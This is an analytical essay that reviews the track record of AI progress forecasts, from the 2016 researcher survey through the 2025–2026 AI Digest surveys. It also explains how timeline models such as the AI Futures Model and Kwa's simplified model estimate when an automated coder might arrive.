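Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without them it is hard to tell whose probabilities to trust. But forecasters have also predicted benchmark scores, company revenues and other results a few months or years ahead, and many of those results are now known. They show how well people predict near-term AI progress, and may indicate whose AGI dates to believe.

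### Calibration and accuracy

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. If she gives 80% intervals for quantities, about 80% of them should contain the true value.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. If five of ten yes-or-no questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who gives 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which questions are more likely to turn out "yes". A second forecaster gives 80% to five of the questions, four of which turn out "yes", and 20% to the other five, one of which does. She is equally well calibrated, and her forecasts are much more informative.

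The Brier score measures this difference. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores 0.25. The second scores 0.04 on eight questions and 0.64 on the other two, an average of 0.16. If she had exaggerated her confidence to 95% and 5%, she would have scored 0.18, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes a version that is easier to read, in which perfect foresight scores 100% and always guessing even odds scores 50%.

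A forecaster's score on one question is weak evidence of her skill. If she gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, she gets a poor score of 0.81, but one in ten of the events she gives a 10% chance should happen. Judging her fairly takes many questions, preferably unrelated ones.

### Forecasts from before the chatbot boom

In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their predictions with events about six years later and judged that, overall, they had neither overestimated nor underestimated progress.

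A later forecasting tournament had a more mixed result. In 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned the website Metaculus to collect forecasts of AI progress, with prize money for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers.

In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) tested the forecasts for bias by checking where each true answer fell within the range Metaculus predicted. If forecasts are unbiased, the answers should be spread evenly, with as many in the lowest tenth of the predicted range as in the highest. The answers were spread evenly across all 69 questions taken together, but results differed by type of question. Benchmark scores tended to be higher than predicted, while computing power and the number of research papers tended to be lower. Economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly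 lower than predicted, though chance could explain that.

These results suggest that AI improves surprisingly fast on tests while its effects elsewhere lag behind. Prieto doubts that the results support such a strong conclusion. One measure of computing power covered supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines.

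The forecasts were not very accurate. About 70% of them beat a uniform forecast, which spreads probability evenly over the whole permitted range, as someone who knew nothing would. On a scale where the uniform forecast scores zero and higher is better, the tournament averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all similar questions on the site. A broader analysis by Metaculus found that its AI forecasts reliably beat naive baselines, which is compatible with these results because such baselines are easy to beat.

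Prieto also found that accuracy did not fall as the time between forecast and answer grew. The comparison was mainly between questions due in under a year and questions due in about two, so it gives little reason to trust longer forecasts.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the questions were known.

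The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to four results that AI later achieved. Three were scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test with questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
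|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

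Climate technology helps explain how the experts lost their advantage. Participants overestimated progress there, and the experts overestimated it most. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the experts' forecast was 60 times too high and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. The experts' greater optimism about technology made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate, so part of their success on AI may reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress in their own subject.

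Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, though. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend. Someone forecasting next year's benchmark scores should probably start with the trend and then consult experts.

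### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Most of the tournament's participants did not specialise in AI. The website AI Digest surveyed a group much closer to the people who build evaluations and timeline models. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

Epoch AI analysed the results with the organizers. Ajeya Cotra finished third. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% by 2040. The term means AI that does every cognitive task better than people, so it is close to TED-AI. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such AI would have extremely bad consequences.

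The table compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. The last column shows the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the outcome.

| Question | Figure given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
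| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two, so respondents as a group showed no strong tendency to overestimate or underestimate scores. The largest benchmark error, on Cybench, arose partly because the survey listed the best score to date as 35%, when the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. Some respondents also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous.

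Respondents did worse on real-world effects. They expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold, but it grew about 4.8-fold, from a higher starting point than the survey's figure. They expected the share of Americans most worried about technology to more than quadruple, but it rose by only about half. Epoch AI suspects they did worse partly because they lacked good data to extrapolate from.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. Their median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's models crossed all three thresholds. Those medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, no better than guessing even odds. The weapons question was hard to resolve because OpenAI changed its categories in April 2025. Binksmith and colleagues expected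 in May to be unable to resolve it, but the final analysis counts it as a "yes".

Seven outcomes from a single year are too few to show whether these people's 80% intervals will contain the outcome 80% of the time in other years. About 77% of all the intervals in the table did, which is close to 80%. But hundreds of people answered the same seven questions, so one surprising outcome could make many of them miss at once, as more than 40% did on revenue.

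### What happened when OpenAI announced o3

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, about three weeks after the survey opened. Its reported FrontierMath score of 24% was already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement gave higher forecasts. On FrontierMath, the earlier median was about 30 percentage points too low and the later one about 10 points too high.

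Epoch AI takes this as a sign that people slightly overreacted to o3. Even so, the o3 news cut the forecast error by about two thirds. Part of the remaining error may also come from a change of measurement. OpenAI reported the 24% itself, while the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, on which o3 scored at most 18.7%. The later median forecast of roughly 50% implied that the best score would about double, and doubling 18.7% gives a little under 40%, almost exactly the final result.

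The survey compares people who answered before o3 was announced with different people who answered afterwards. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the leaderboard includes 138 people from the first group and 275 from the second. Those who waited until late December or January may have differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot show exactly how much o3 changed any one person's forecast.

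### Whether short timelines went with better scores

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, for example on FrontierMath, but neither group's forecasts were clearly better. Across the five benchmarks, the average forecasting score was −0.014 for people with timelines of 2030 or earlier and +0.059 for the rest, where higher is better. Individual scores on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2, and the small difference between the groups could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The short-timeline group would probably have scored higher than the other group if AI had far exceeded the median forecasts, and lower if progress had stalled.

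Some people with short timelines did very well. Among the AI Futures Project's staff, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo placed 8th among those who answered before o3. Compared with other respondents, the three did particularly well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose more slowly than the median forecast. Their worst results came from expecting too much progress on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench. These rankings cover only staff who agreed to publish their names with their forecasts, so they may overstate how well the team did. Eli Lifland, who chose the scoring method and decided how to resolve the questions, kept his own forecasts anonymous.

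### How forecasts for 2026 are doing

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. It covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, as well as uplift, which is more closely related to whether AI can automate AI research. The final results won't be known until the year ends, but forecasts from other groups already allow some comparisons.

*AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from several groups with events up to October 2026. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and predicted a best FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Those forecasts were more optimistic than most panelists' forecasts, but the best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of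 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July.

Todd attributes some of these errors to thinking about percentages in the wrong way. Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, and the natural scale for such a curve is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)). On that scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. FrontierMath went from −3.9 (2%) to −0.4 (40.7%) during 2025. Another rise of the same size would bring it to 3.1, or 96%, by the end of 2026, which is close to what happened.

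That calculation is less impressive than it looks because it depends on the starting point. Someone who started from o3's 24%, which was announced in the same month that many of the forecasts were made, would find a much smaller step during 2025 and predict only 60% for the end of 2026. Extrapolating on the right scale avoids one common mistake, but the forecaster still has to decide which past scores represent the trend.

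The most striking miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median estimate of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the summer of 2026, top human forecasters and AI forecasting systems still gave a 5% chance of AI solving one that year. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, that September.

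Cotra reached a milder conclusion in her interim review, *hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She found that AI was gaining the ability to do the tasks on her January list 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

All these interim checks are more likely to find underestimates than overestimates. If a forecaster predicts that a score will reach 50% by the end of December, a score above 50% in March shows that the forecast was too low, but an overestimate can't be confirmed until the year ends. Todd, for instance, predicted revenue of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year and concedes that this may be too high. The errors found so far are real, but the balance between underestimates and overestimates may change once every question has an answer.

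By contrast, forecasts have tended to overestimate AI's effects on jobs. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) reports that 32% of respondents to a 2025 business survey expected AI to reduce their organizations' headcount, but only 14% reported such a reduction a year later. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Forecasters can therefore underestimate what models can do and how much customers will pay for them, while overestimating how soon AI will change the workplace.

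### From a good year to a good AGI date

Respondents to the 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2030. The AI Futures Project infers that AI would "naively" seem roughly on track for 2030. But respondents with later dates predicted the benchmarks just as well, so the same reasoning would also put AI on track for their dates.

An AGI date depends on how fast AI improves on tests and on how much improvement is enough. Scoring one-year forecasts tests only the first. Suppose two people agree that METR's time horizon doubles every four months, so they make identical predictions and get identical scores every year. If one of them thinks AGI requires a horizon 1,000 times as long as the other does, their AGI dates are about ten doublings, or more than three years, apart. Someone who thinks the horizon measures the wrong skills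 could make the same yearly predictions and expect AGI decades later. Epoch AI describes a real disagreement of this kind between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, in which they differ less about benchmark scores than about what the scores mean.

As with Cotra's five benchmark predictions, correlation weakens even the test of the first part. If *n* questions have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

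*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the survey's five benchmarks are worth about 1.7. Imagine that one forecaster is good enough to beat a rival on 60% of independent questions. It would take about 68 such questions before her expected lead was large enough to rule out luck at the usual 5% level. At 1.7 a year, that would take 40 years, and 90% of the survey's respondents expect high-level machine intelligence long before then.

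How strongly the 2022 tournament counts against the superforecasters also depends on how correlated the four AI results were. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four happening, compared with 1 in 500 for the experts'. That would be strong evidence against the superforecasters and would favor the experts by 65 to 1. At the other extreme, suppose that any AI able to win olympiad gold would also reach the other three scores. The chance of all four is then the chance of the gold medal, which superforecasters put at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. The superforecasters were still wrong, but the evidence would favor the experts by less than 4 to 1.

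Some specialists treat all the underestimates since 2022 as a single error, according to Astral Codex Ten. They think people failed to foresee one unusually fast period, which is no reason to expect them to underestimate the next one. Others suspect that the standard method of starting from historical base rates and adjusting a little works badly for AI, and that reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws (the regular improvement of AI with more computation and data) works better than it usually does.

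The timing of the misses gives some support to the second view. Forecasters who made predictions for 2026 already knew how fast progress had been in 2024 and 2025, and many still underestimated it. Todd admits to placing early forecasts about halfway between the older, slower trend and the recent one. But AI Digest's respondents did not consistently underestimate benchmark progress in 2025, and the researchers of 2016 did not underestimate progress either. The evidence points to a bias among people who give the recent trend too little weight, and it would justify moving their short-range forecasts toward that trend. It is much weaker evidence of how long the trend will last.

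### Accuracy and long-run views in the tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its tournament partly to find out whether accurate short-range forecasters hold different long-range views. Nobody could yet measure accuracy in 2022, so the institute first scored participants on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that those who did this best were much less worried about extinction. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

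That paper suggests that the best predictors probably understood their opponents' arguments best. Another explanation is that people often assume others think as they do, so someone with a near-typical view will predict others well without understanding them. Since most participants gave low probabilities of extinction, this habit would have made those with low estimates better at predicting others.

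Once real outcomes were available, the participants who were less worried about long-run risks no longer seemed to be better forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about those risks, and none was statistically significant. Forecasting accuracy was therefore no longer a reason to trust the less worried participants more.

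Skill may still matter for long-range questions despite the absence of a correlation. Scores on 38 questions are only a rough measure of each person's skill, and noise in that measure weakens its correlation with anything else. If a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which is barely detectable with 169 people. Another limitation is that the long-range questions were about catastrophe. Someone may expect AGI soon and think it will be safe, so the result doesn't show whether accurate forecasters are better at predicting when AGI will arrive.

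The tournament's next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One of them, which is close to a scored AGI forecast, asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome only 1.09 times as much probability as the experts did (99% against 91%), and it will be almost as hard as it is now to tell which group is more accurate.

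## How current timeline models turn measurements into dates

Timeline models date AGI by estimating how fast AI is progressing and how much progress AGI requires. The most detailed one in use is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 and has revised several times since. It has 33 inputs, while Kwa's simplified version at METR has eight. A few inputs come from data, but most are educated guesses, so the models are most useful for showing which guesses the date depends on.

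### Effective compute and the level needed for AC

The AI Futures Model measures progress in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by software efficiency. If a company's training computation grows 2.6-fold a year and its software efficiency grows fivefold, its effective compute grows 13-fold. The model uses projections of the leading company's computing power and human staff as inputs, and calculates software efficiency itself.

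The model then needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) requires. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model, defines this requirement with a thought experiment in which a future AI system is brought back to the present. An AI company removes all its human coders and lets the system use 5% of the company's computing power. The system counts as an AC if the company then progresses as fast as it would with human coders and no AI.

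Nobody can run that test, so the December version estimated the level from METR's time horizon. The forecaster estimates how fast the horizon doubles now, how the doubling time will change, and what 80% horizon an AC would need. The model then converts the doublings into effective compute. If the horizon doubles every four months, or three times a year, and effective compute grows 13-fold a year, each doubling corresponds to about 2.35 times as much effective compute, since 2.35³ is about 13. An AC that is ten doublings away would need about 5,000 times today's effective compute. That would take 40 months at the same growth rate, but it could take longer if growth in computing power slows, or less time if AI speeds up research.

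The AI Futures Project corrected an error in this conversion in August 2026. The model had assumed that effective compute was growing only as fast as human researchers could manage alone. AI was already speeding up that growth, so each doubling of the horizon had used more effective compute than the model recorded. The model therefore underestimated the effective compute required for AC. It then included AI's help when projecting how soon that requirement would be met, which made the predicted date too early.

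### The feedback from automated research

Better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The model represents this by having the share of coding tasks that AI can do rise along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. By default the curve levels off at 105%, so that AI reaches 100% at a finite level of effective compute. Human coders move to the tasks that AI can't yet do. Extra work on one kind of task hardly makes up for a shortage on another, so the tasks left to humans limit overall output.

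Extra coding labour also has diminishing returns. With the default inputs, quadrupling the number of coders only about doubles the team's speed. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which limits how much extra coding labour can speed it up. That limit is very uncertain, and the model's inputs give a 90% range of 2x to about 200x for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour.

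Finally, the model multiplies the rate of experiments by research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The product is research effort, *R*. Software efficiency, *S*, improves at a yearly rate proportional to

*R* / *S*^β

where β sets how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. If β is 0.65, software that has become five times as efficient needs about 2.8 times as much research effort to keep improving at the same rate. Doubling research effort once therefore doubles the pace only temporarily. To keep the pace up, effort has to go on growing.

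Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of the speed-up at Anthropic implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. With Lifland's December 2025 inputs, improvements in research taste alone made each doubling of AI's contribution faster than the last in 38% of simulations. In the median case, without extra computing power or better coding, each doubling would have taken 20% longer than the one before.

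Evidence about research taste is only starting to appear. Brendan Halstead, the third author of the August update, cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tests with checkable answers. Lifland made his assumptions about AI's research taste slightly more optimistic because of the same work. The team also began accounting for the time a company needs to train a new model with each improved method, which makes the fastest jumps from AC to superintelligence less likely.

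### Simulations with uncertain inputs

A forecaster gives the model a range for each uncertain input. The computer draws one value from each range, calculates a date, and repeats the process many times. The share of simulations that reach AC by a given year is the model's probability that AC arrives by then. The draws can be correlated. For example, the AI Futures Project assumes that if coding ability improves quickly, research taste probably will too.

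The authors use the same equations but choose their own inputs, and each then adjusts the result for what the model leaves out. The table shows their August AC forecasts from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
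| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters nearly agree on how soon AC could arrive but differ by 40 years on how late it could be. Their medians, which get most of the attention, are about two years apart. All three shortened their timelines in November after METR's report on Anthropic, so the table is a better guide to how the model responds to different inputs than to what they believe now.

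### Three ways to set the threshold

The horizon method has two weaknesses that the AI Futures Project calls huge. Nobody knows what horizon an AC needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough. The project's inputs have ranged from one year of human work, which has been Kokotajlo's estimate since April, to about 125 years. People also disagree about whether the horizon will grow superexponentially. Because of these weaknesses, the project added two other methods in August.

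One approach uses coding uplift. The forecaster enters the current uplift and how long the gain (uplift minus one) takes to double. These two figures determine the shape of the model's automation curve, and the model calculates the effective compute at which AI alone would meet the definition of AC. The forecaster no longer has to guess this threshold directly.

The other uses the annualized revenue of the leading AI company. The project compared revenue with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. The index rises by about 15 points a year, which would imply tenfold revenue growth every year. Its forecasters expect growth to slow soon, so their medians for the current annual rate are between fivefold and sevenfold. They then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first reaches AC.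 If that is ten times today's figure, the company would reach AC in 12 months at tenfold growth, 14 at sevenfold and 17 at fivefold. If it is 30 times, fivefold growth would take 25 months.

Revenue has the loosest connection to coding ability. It also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that revenue could keep rising through trial projects and generous financing even if AI stopped improving. Competition between equally good companies could also push revenue down while AI improved.

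Each author assigns weights to the three methods, and the model combines the methods' probabilities in those proportions. Uplift gets the most weight. In Kokotajlo's forecast it gets about half, according to figures that a reader copied from the model's website. The model doesn't average dates, so if one method pointed to 2028 and another to 2040, the combined forecast would have a peak near each year instead of one around 2034.

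The authors favour uplift because they are less unsure what level of uplift corresponds to AC, and they expect uplift to grow more steadily than the horizon. Kokotajlo had written in December 2025 that he would rather extrapolate uplift if someone measured it well every six months. He also worried that METR would more or less give up on measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks are so expensive to build and to time.

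The horizon's main advantage over uplift is that researchers can measure it more directly. That advantage shrank during 2026. METR could not settle on a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in November Kinniment and colleagues concluded that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. But good data on uplift is still lacking too. The evidence consists mostly of staff surveys and METR's experiment, which disagree about current uplift by a factor of more than three.

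### The three-input uplift calculation

The AI Futures Project also published a version of the uplift method that anyone can do on a calculator. If the gain keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait for AC is

wait = *d* × log₂[(*U*_AC − 1) / (*U*_now − 1)]

where *d* is the doubling time of the gain, *U*_now is current uplift and *U*_AC is the uplift at which AC arrives. Kokotajlo's medians in August 2026 were 5 months, 2x and 20x. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. AC arrives in May 2028.

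The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at Kokotajlo's medians.

| Change | Wait | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Current uplift 4x (Anthropic's staff survey) | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Current uplift 1.7x (Greenblatt's estimate for all research labour) | 24 months | August 2028 |
| Current uplift 1.04x (METR's figure for new developers) | 44 months | spring 2030 |
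| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 7 months | 30 months | February 2029 |
| AC needs 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

The threshold has little effect, because raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than one doubling. Current uplift also has little effect between 1.7x and 2x, but it has a large effect near 1x, where a small error in uplift is a large error in the gain. Lowering current uplift from 1.7x to 1.04x adds 20 months. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, because METR thinks the figure is too low.

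The wait until AC is proportional to the doubling time, which no one has measured well. Participants in METR's 2026 survey expected their gain to take about 20 months to double. If they were right and the other inputs stayed the same, AC would arrive in 2033.

The calculation can also serve as a small simulation that treats all nine combinations of current uplift (1.7x, 2x or 4x) and doubling time (3.5, 5 or 7 months) as equally likely. AC then arrives between May 2027 and May 2029, with a median of March 2028. This range is probably too narrow, because the simulation treats the inputs as independent. Someone who believes the 4x uplift reported by Anthropic's staff will tend to believe the fast growth that the same surveys imply, so the extreme combinations are more likely than the middle ones.

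When the full model uses only the uplift method, Kokotajlo's median is October 2027. That is seven months earlier than the simple calculation, even though AC in the full model typically corresponds to a higher uplift of 32x. The date is earlier because the full model lets AI speed up research, which brings better AI sooner, and because its automation curve makes the gain double faster as the last tasks become automatable.

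A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog questioned whether any speed-up shows that a company could do without its programmers. If humans do 5% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the speed-up is 20x (1/0.05), but nothing gets finished without the humans. One reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so the speed-up is a reasonable measure of how close AI is to doing all of it. That reasoning holds if the last 5% of the work resembles the 5% before it. If the last 5% consists of deciding what to build and noticing when a result is wrong, the speed-up could pass 20x well before AC. The reader suggested tracking something closer to the milestone, such as whether small companies whose staff have no coding experience successfully ship software.

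### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa admired the AI Futures Model's detail but thought that it was hard to understand and too sensitive to the time horizon. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents his alternative, which took about 15 hours to build and write up. It has two equations:

d*S*/d*t* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1−β)

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*E*₀ / (*C* × *S*))^*v*)

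Here *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is computing power, *S* is software efficiency and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power add, and β again makes improvements harder to find over time. *E*₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly further gains lead to more automation.

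The term *L*/(1 − *f*) represents the feedback. When AI can do half the tasks, humans put all their labour into the other half, so each of those tasks gets twice as much. When AI can do 99%, each remaining task gets 100 times as much. Kwa assumes that humans are always the bottleneck, because AI does its share so much faster.

For January 2026, he assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks and that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. In his model, the human workforce doubles every year and computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, after which both grow more slowly. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, a wide range because *v* is so uncertain. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high.

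This model contains the three-input uplift calculation. When humans are the bottleneck, uplift is 1/(1 − *f*), so the gain is *f*/(1 − *f*). According to the second equation, the gain equals (*C* × *S* / *E*₀)^*v*, which doubles at regular intervals as long as effective compute grows at a constant rate. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year and the pace of automation is in the middle of Kwa's range, the gain doubles about every nine months. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months corresponds to the fastest pace in Kwa's range.

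If the gain doubles every nine months, a simple extrapolation from 1.6x in January 2026 reaches 20x near the end of 2029 and 100x, which is 99% automation, in autumn 2031. The simulation gives somewhat later dates, as expected if computing power grows more slowly after 2029. Much of the gap between Kokotajlo's dates and Kwa's therefore comes from the doubling time of the gain. Most of the rest comes from the choice of milestone, because automating 99% of all AI research is harder than automating coding. David Rein, Kwa's colleague, thinks automation will be slower than the fast part of Kwa's range, which would add about seven months to the extrapolation.

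Kwa deliberately simplifies his model, mostly to avoid predicting dates that are too early. He excludes superexponential growth in ability. The share of research done by AI approaches 100% but never reaches it, and plenty of work on automated tasks cannot make up for a shortage on the others. He also doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, because he thinks early research taste is continuous with the planning that coding requires. The model therefore cannot show how fast AI would improve after it surpasses human researchers. One simplification pushes the predicted dates earlier, because he lets extra computing power replace labour slightly more easily than the AI Futures Model does.

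When Kwa varied one input at a time, slower automation and a higher β delayed the date most, but neither moved the median past 2036 unless he chose a value near the pessimistic end of its range. He concludes that any reasonable timeline model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. That is a strong claim, given that he took his ranges from earlier models and from asking around. The model does show that early dates don't require superexponential growth, as long as computing power and software efficiency keep growing and automation keeps following the same S-shaped curve.

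### How much superexponential growth matters

The AI Futures Project expects superexponential growth because it expects AI eventually to outperform humans on tasks of any length. That would make the horizon infinite, and a trend can reach infinity by a finite date only if its doublings keep getting faster. A physicist who reads the project's blog called such trends "unphysical" and considers an exponential the natural default.

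Even if the project is right about the distant future, its argument doesn't show when the doublings start to shorten. An exponential trend with a constant doubling time may also be enough in practice. Starting from three hours, a horizon that doubles every four months would pass 10,000 years of human work, longer than any human project, in about seven and a half years.

The timing matters because small changes add up over many doublings. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

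*d* × (1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*)

A forecast could start from Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026 with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, and assume that the first doubling takes four months. From that starting point, a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) is 9.3 doublings away, and one of 125 working years is 16.3 away.

| Each doubling takes | AC needs one year | AC needs 125 years |
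|---|---|---|
| 5% longer than the last | February 2030 | May 2034 |
| The same time | May 2029 | September 2031 |
| 5% less than the last | October 2028 | January 2030 |
| 10% less than the last | May 2028 | December 2028 |

For the 125-year threshold, a 5% change in either direction moves the date by 1.5 to 3 years. The full model can be even more sensitive because it also includes slower growth in computing power and feedback from automated research. METR reports that changing the superexponential growth input alone could move AC from 2028 to 2049. When Kokotajlo replaced superexponential growth with exponential growth in December 2025, his model's date for AC became 2034, five years later than before. Using the recent doubling time of about four months brought the date forward to 2030.

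Past measurements can hardly distinguish a steady trend from an accelerating one. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the horizon after four doublings is only 22% longer than a steady trend would give over the same period. That difference is small compared with the measurement uncertainty, since the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo leaned against interpreting the faster growth since 2024 as superexponential. Other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones that nobody expects to grow superexponentially. He thought a likelier cause was that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, which they could not keep doing at the same pace once it used most of their training computation. Growth would then fall back toward its long-run average. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project noted that new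 models had instead stayed on the fast trend.

The same arithmetic explains part of uplift's appeal. In Kokotajlo's calculation, AC is only 4.25 doublings of the gain away, so small changes in doubling time have less time to build up. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the wait would fall from 21 months to 18. The same change cuts the wait for a one-year horizon from 37 months to 25. Using uplift thus makes the forecast depend less on a number that nobody can observe yet, but more on today's uplift, which people often misjudge.

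### Whether agreement between methods is confirmation

The agreement between the three methods made Kokotajlo more confident in August, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods could fail separately. He guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, but all three methods use the same projections of computing power and staff and the same equations for how AI speeds up research. If AI research needs much more computing power than the model assumes, every method will predict AC too early.

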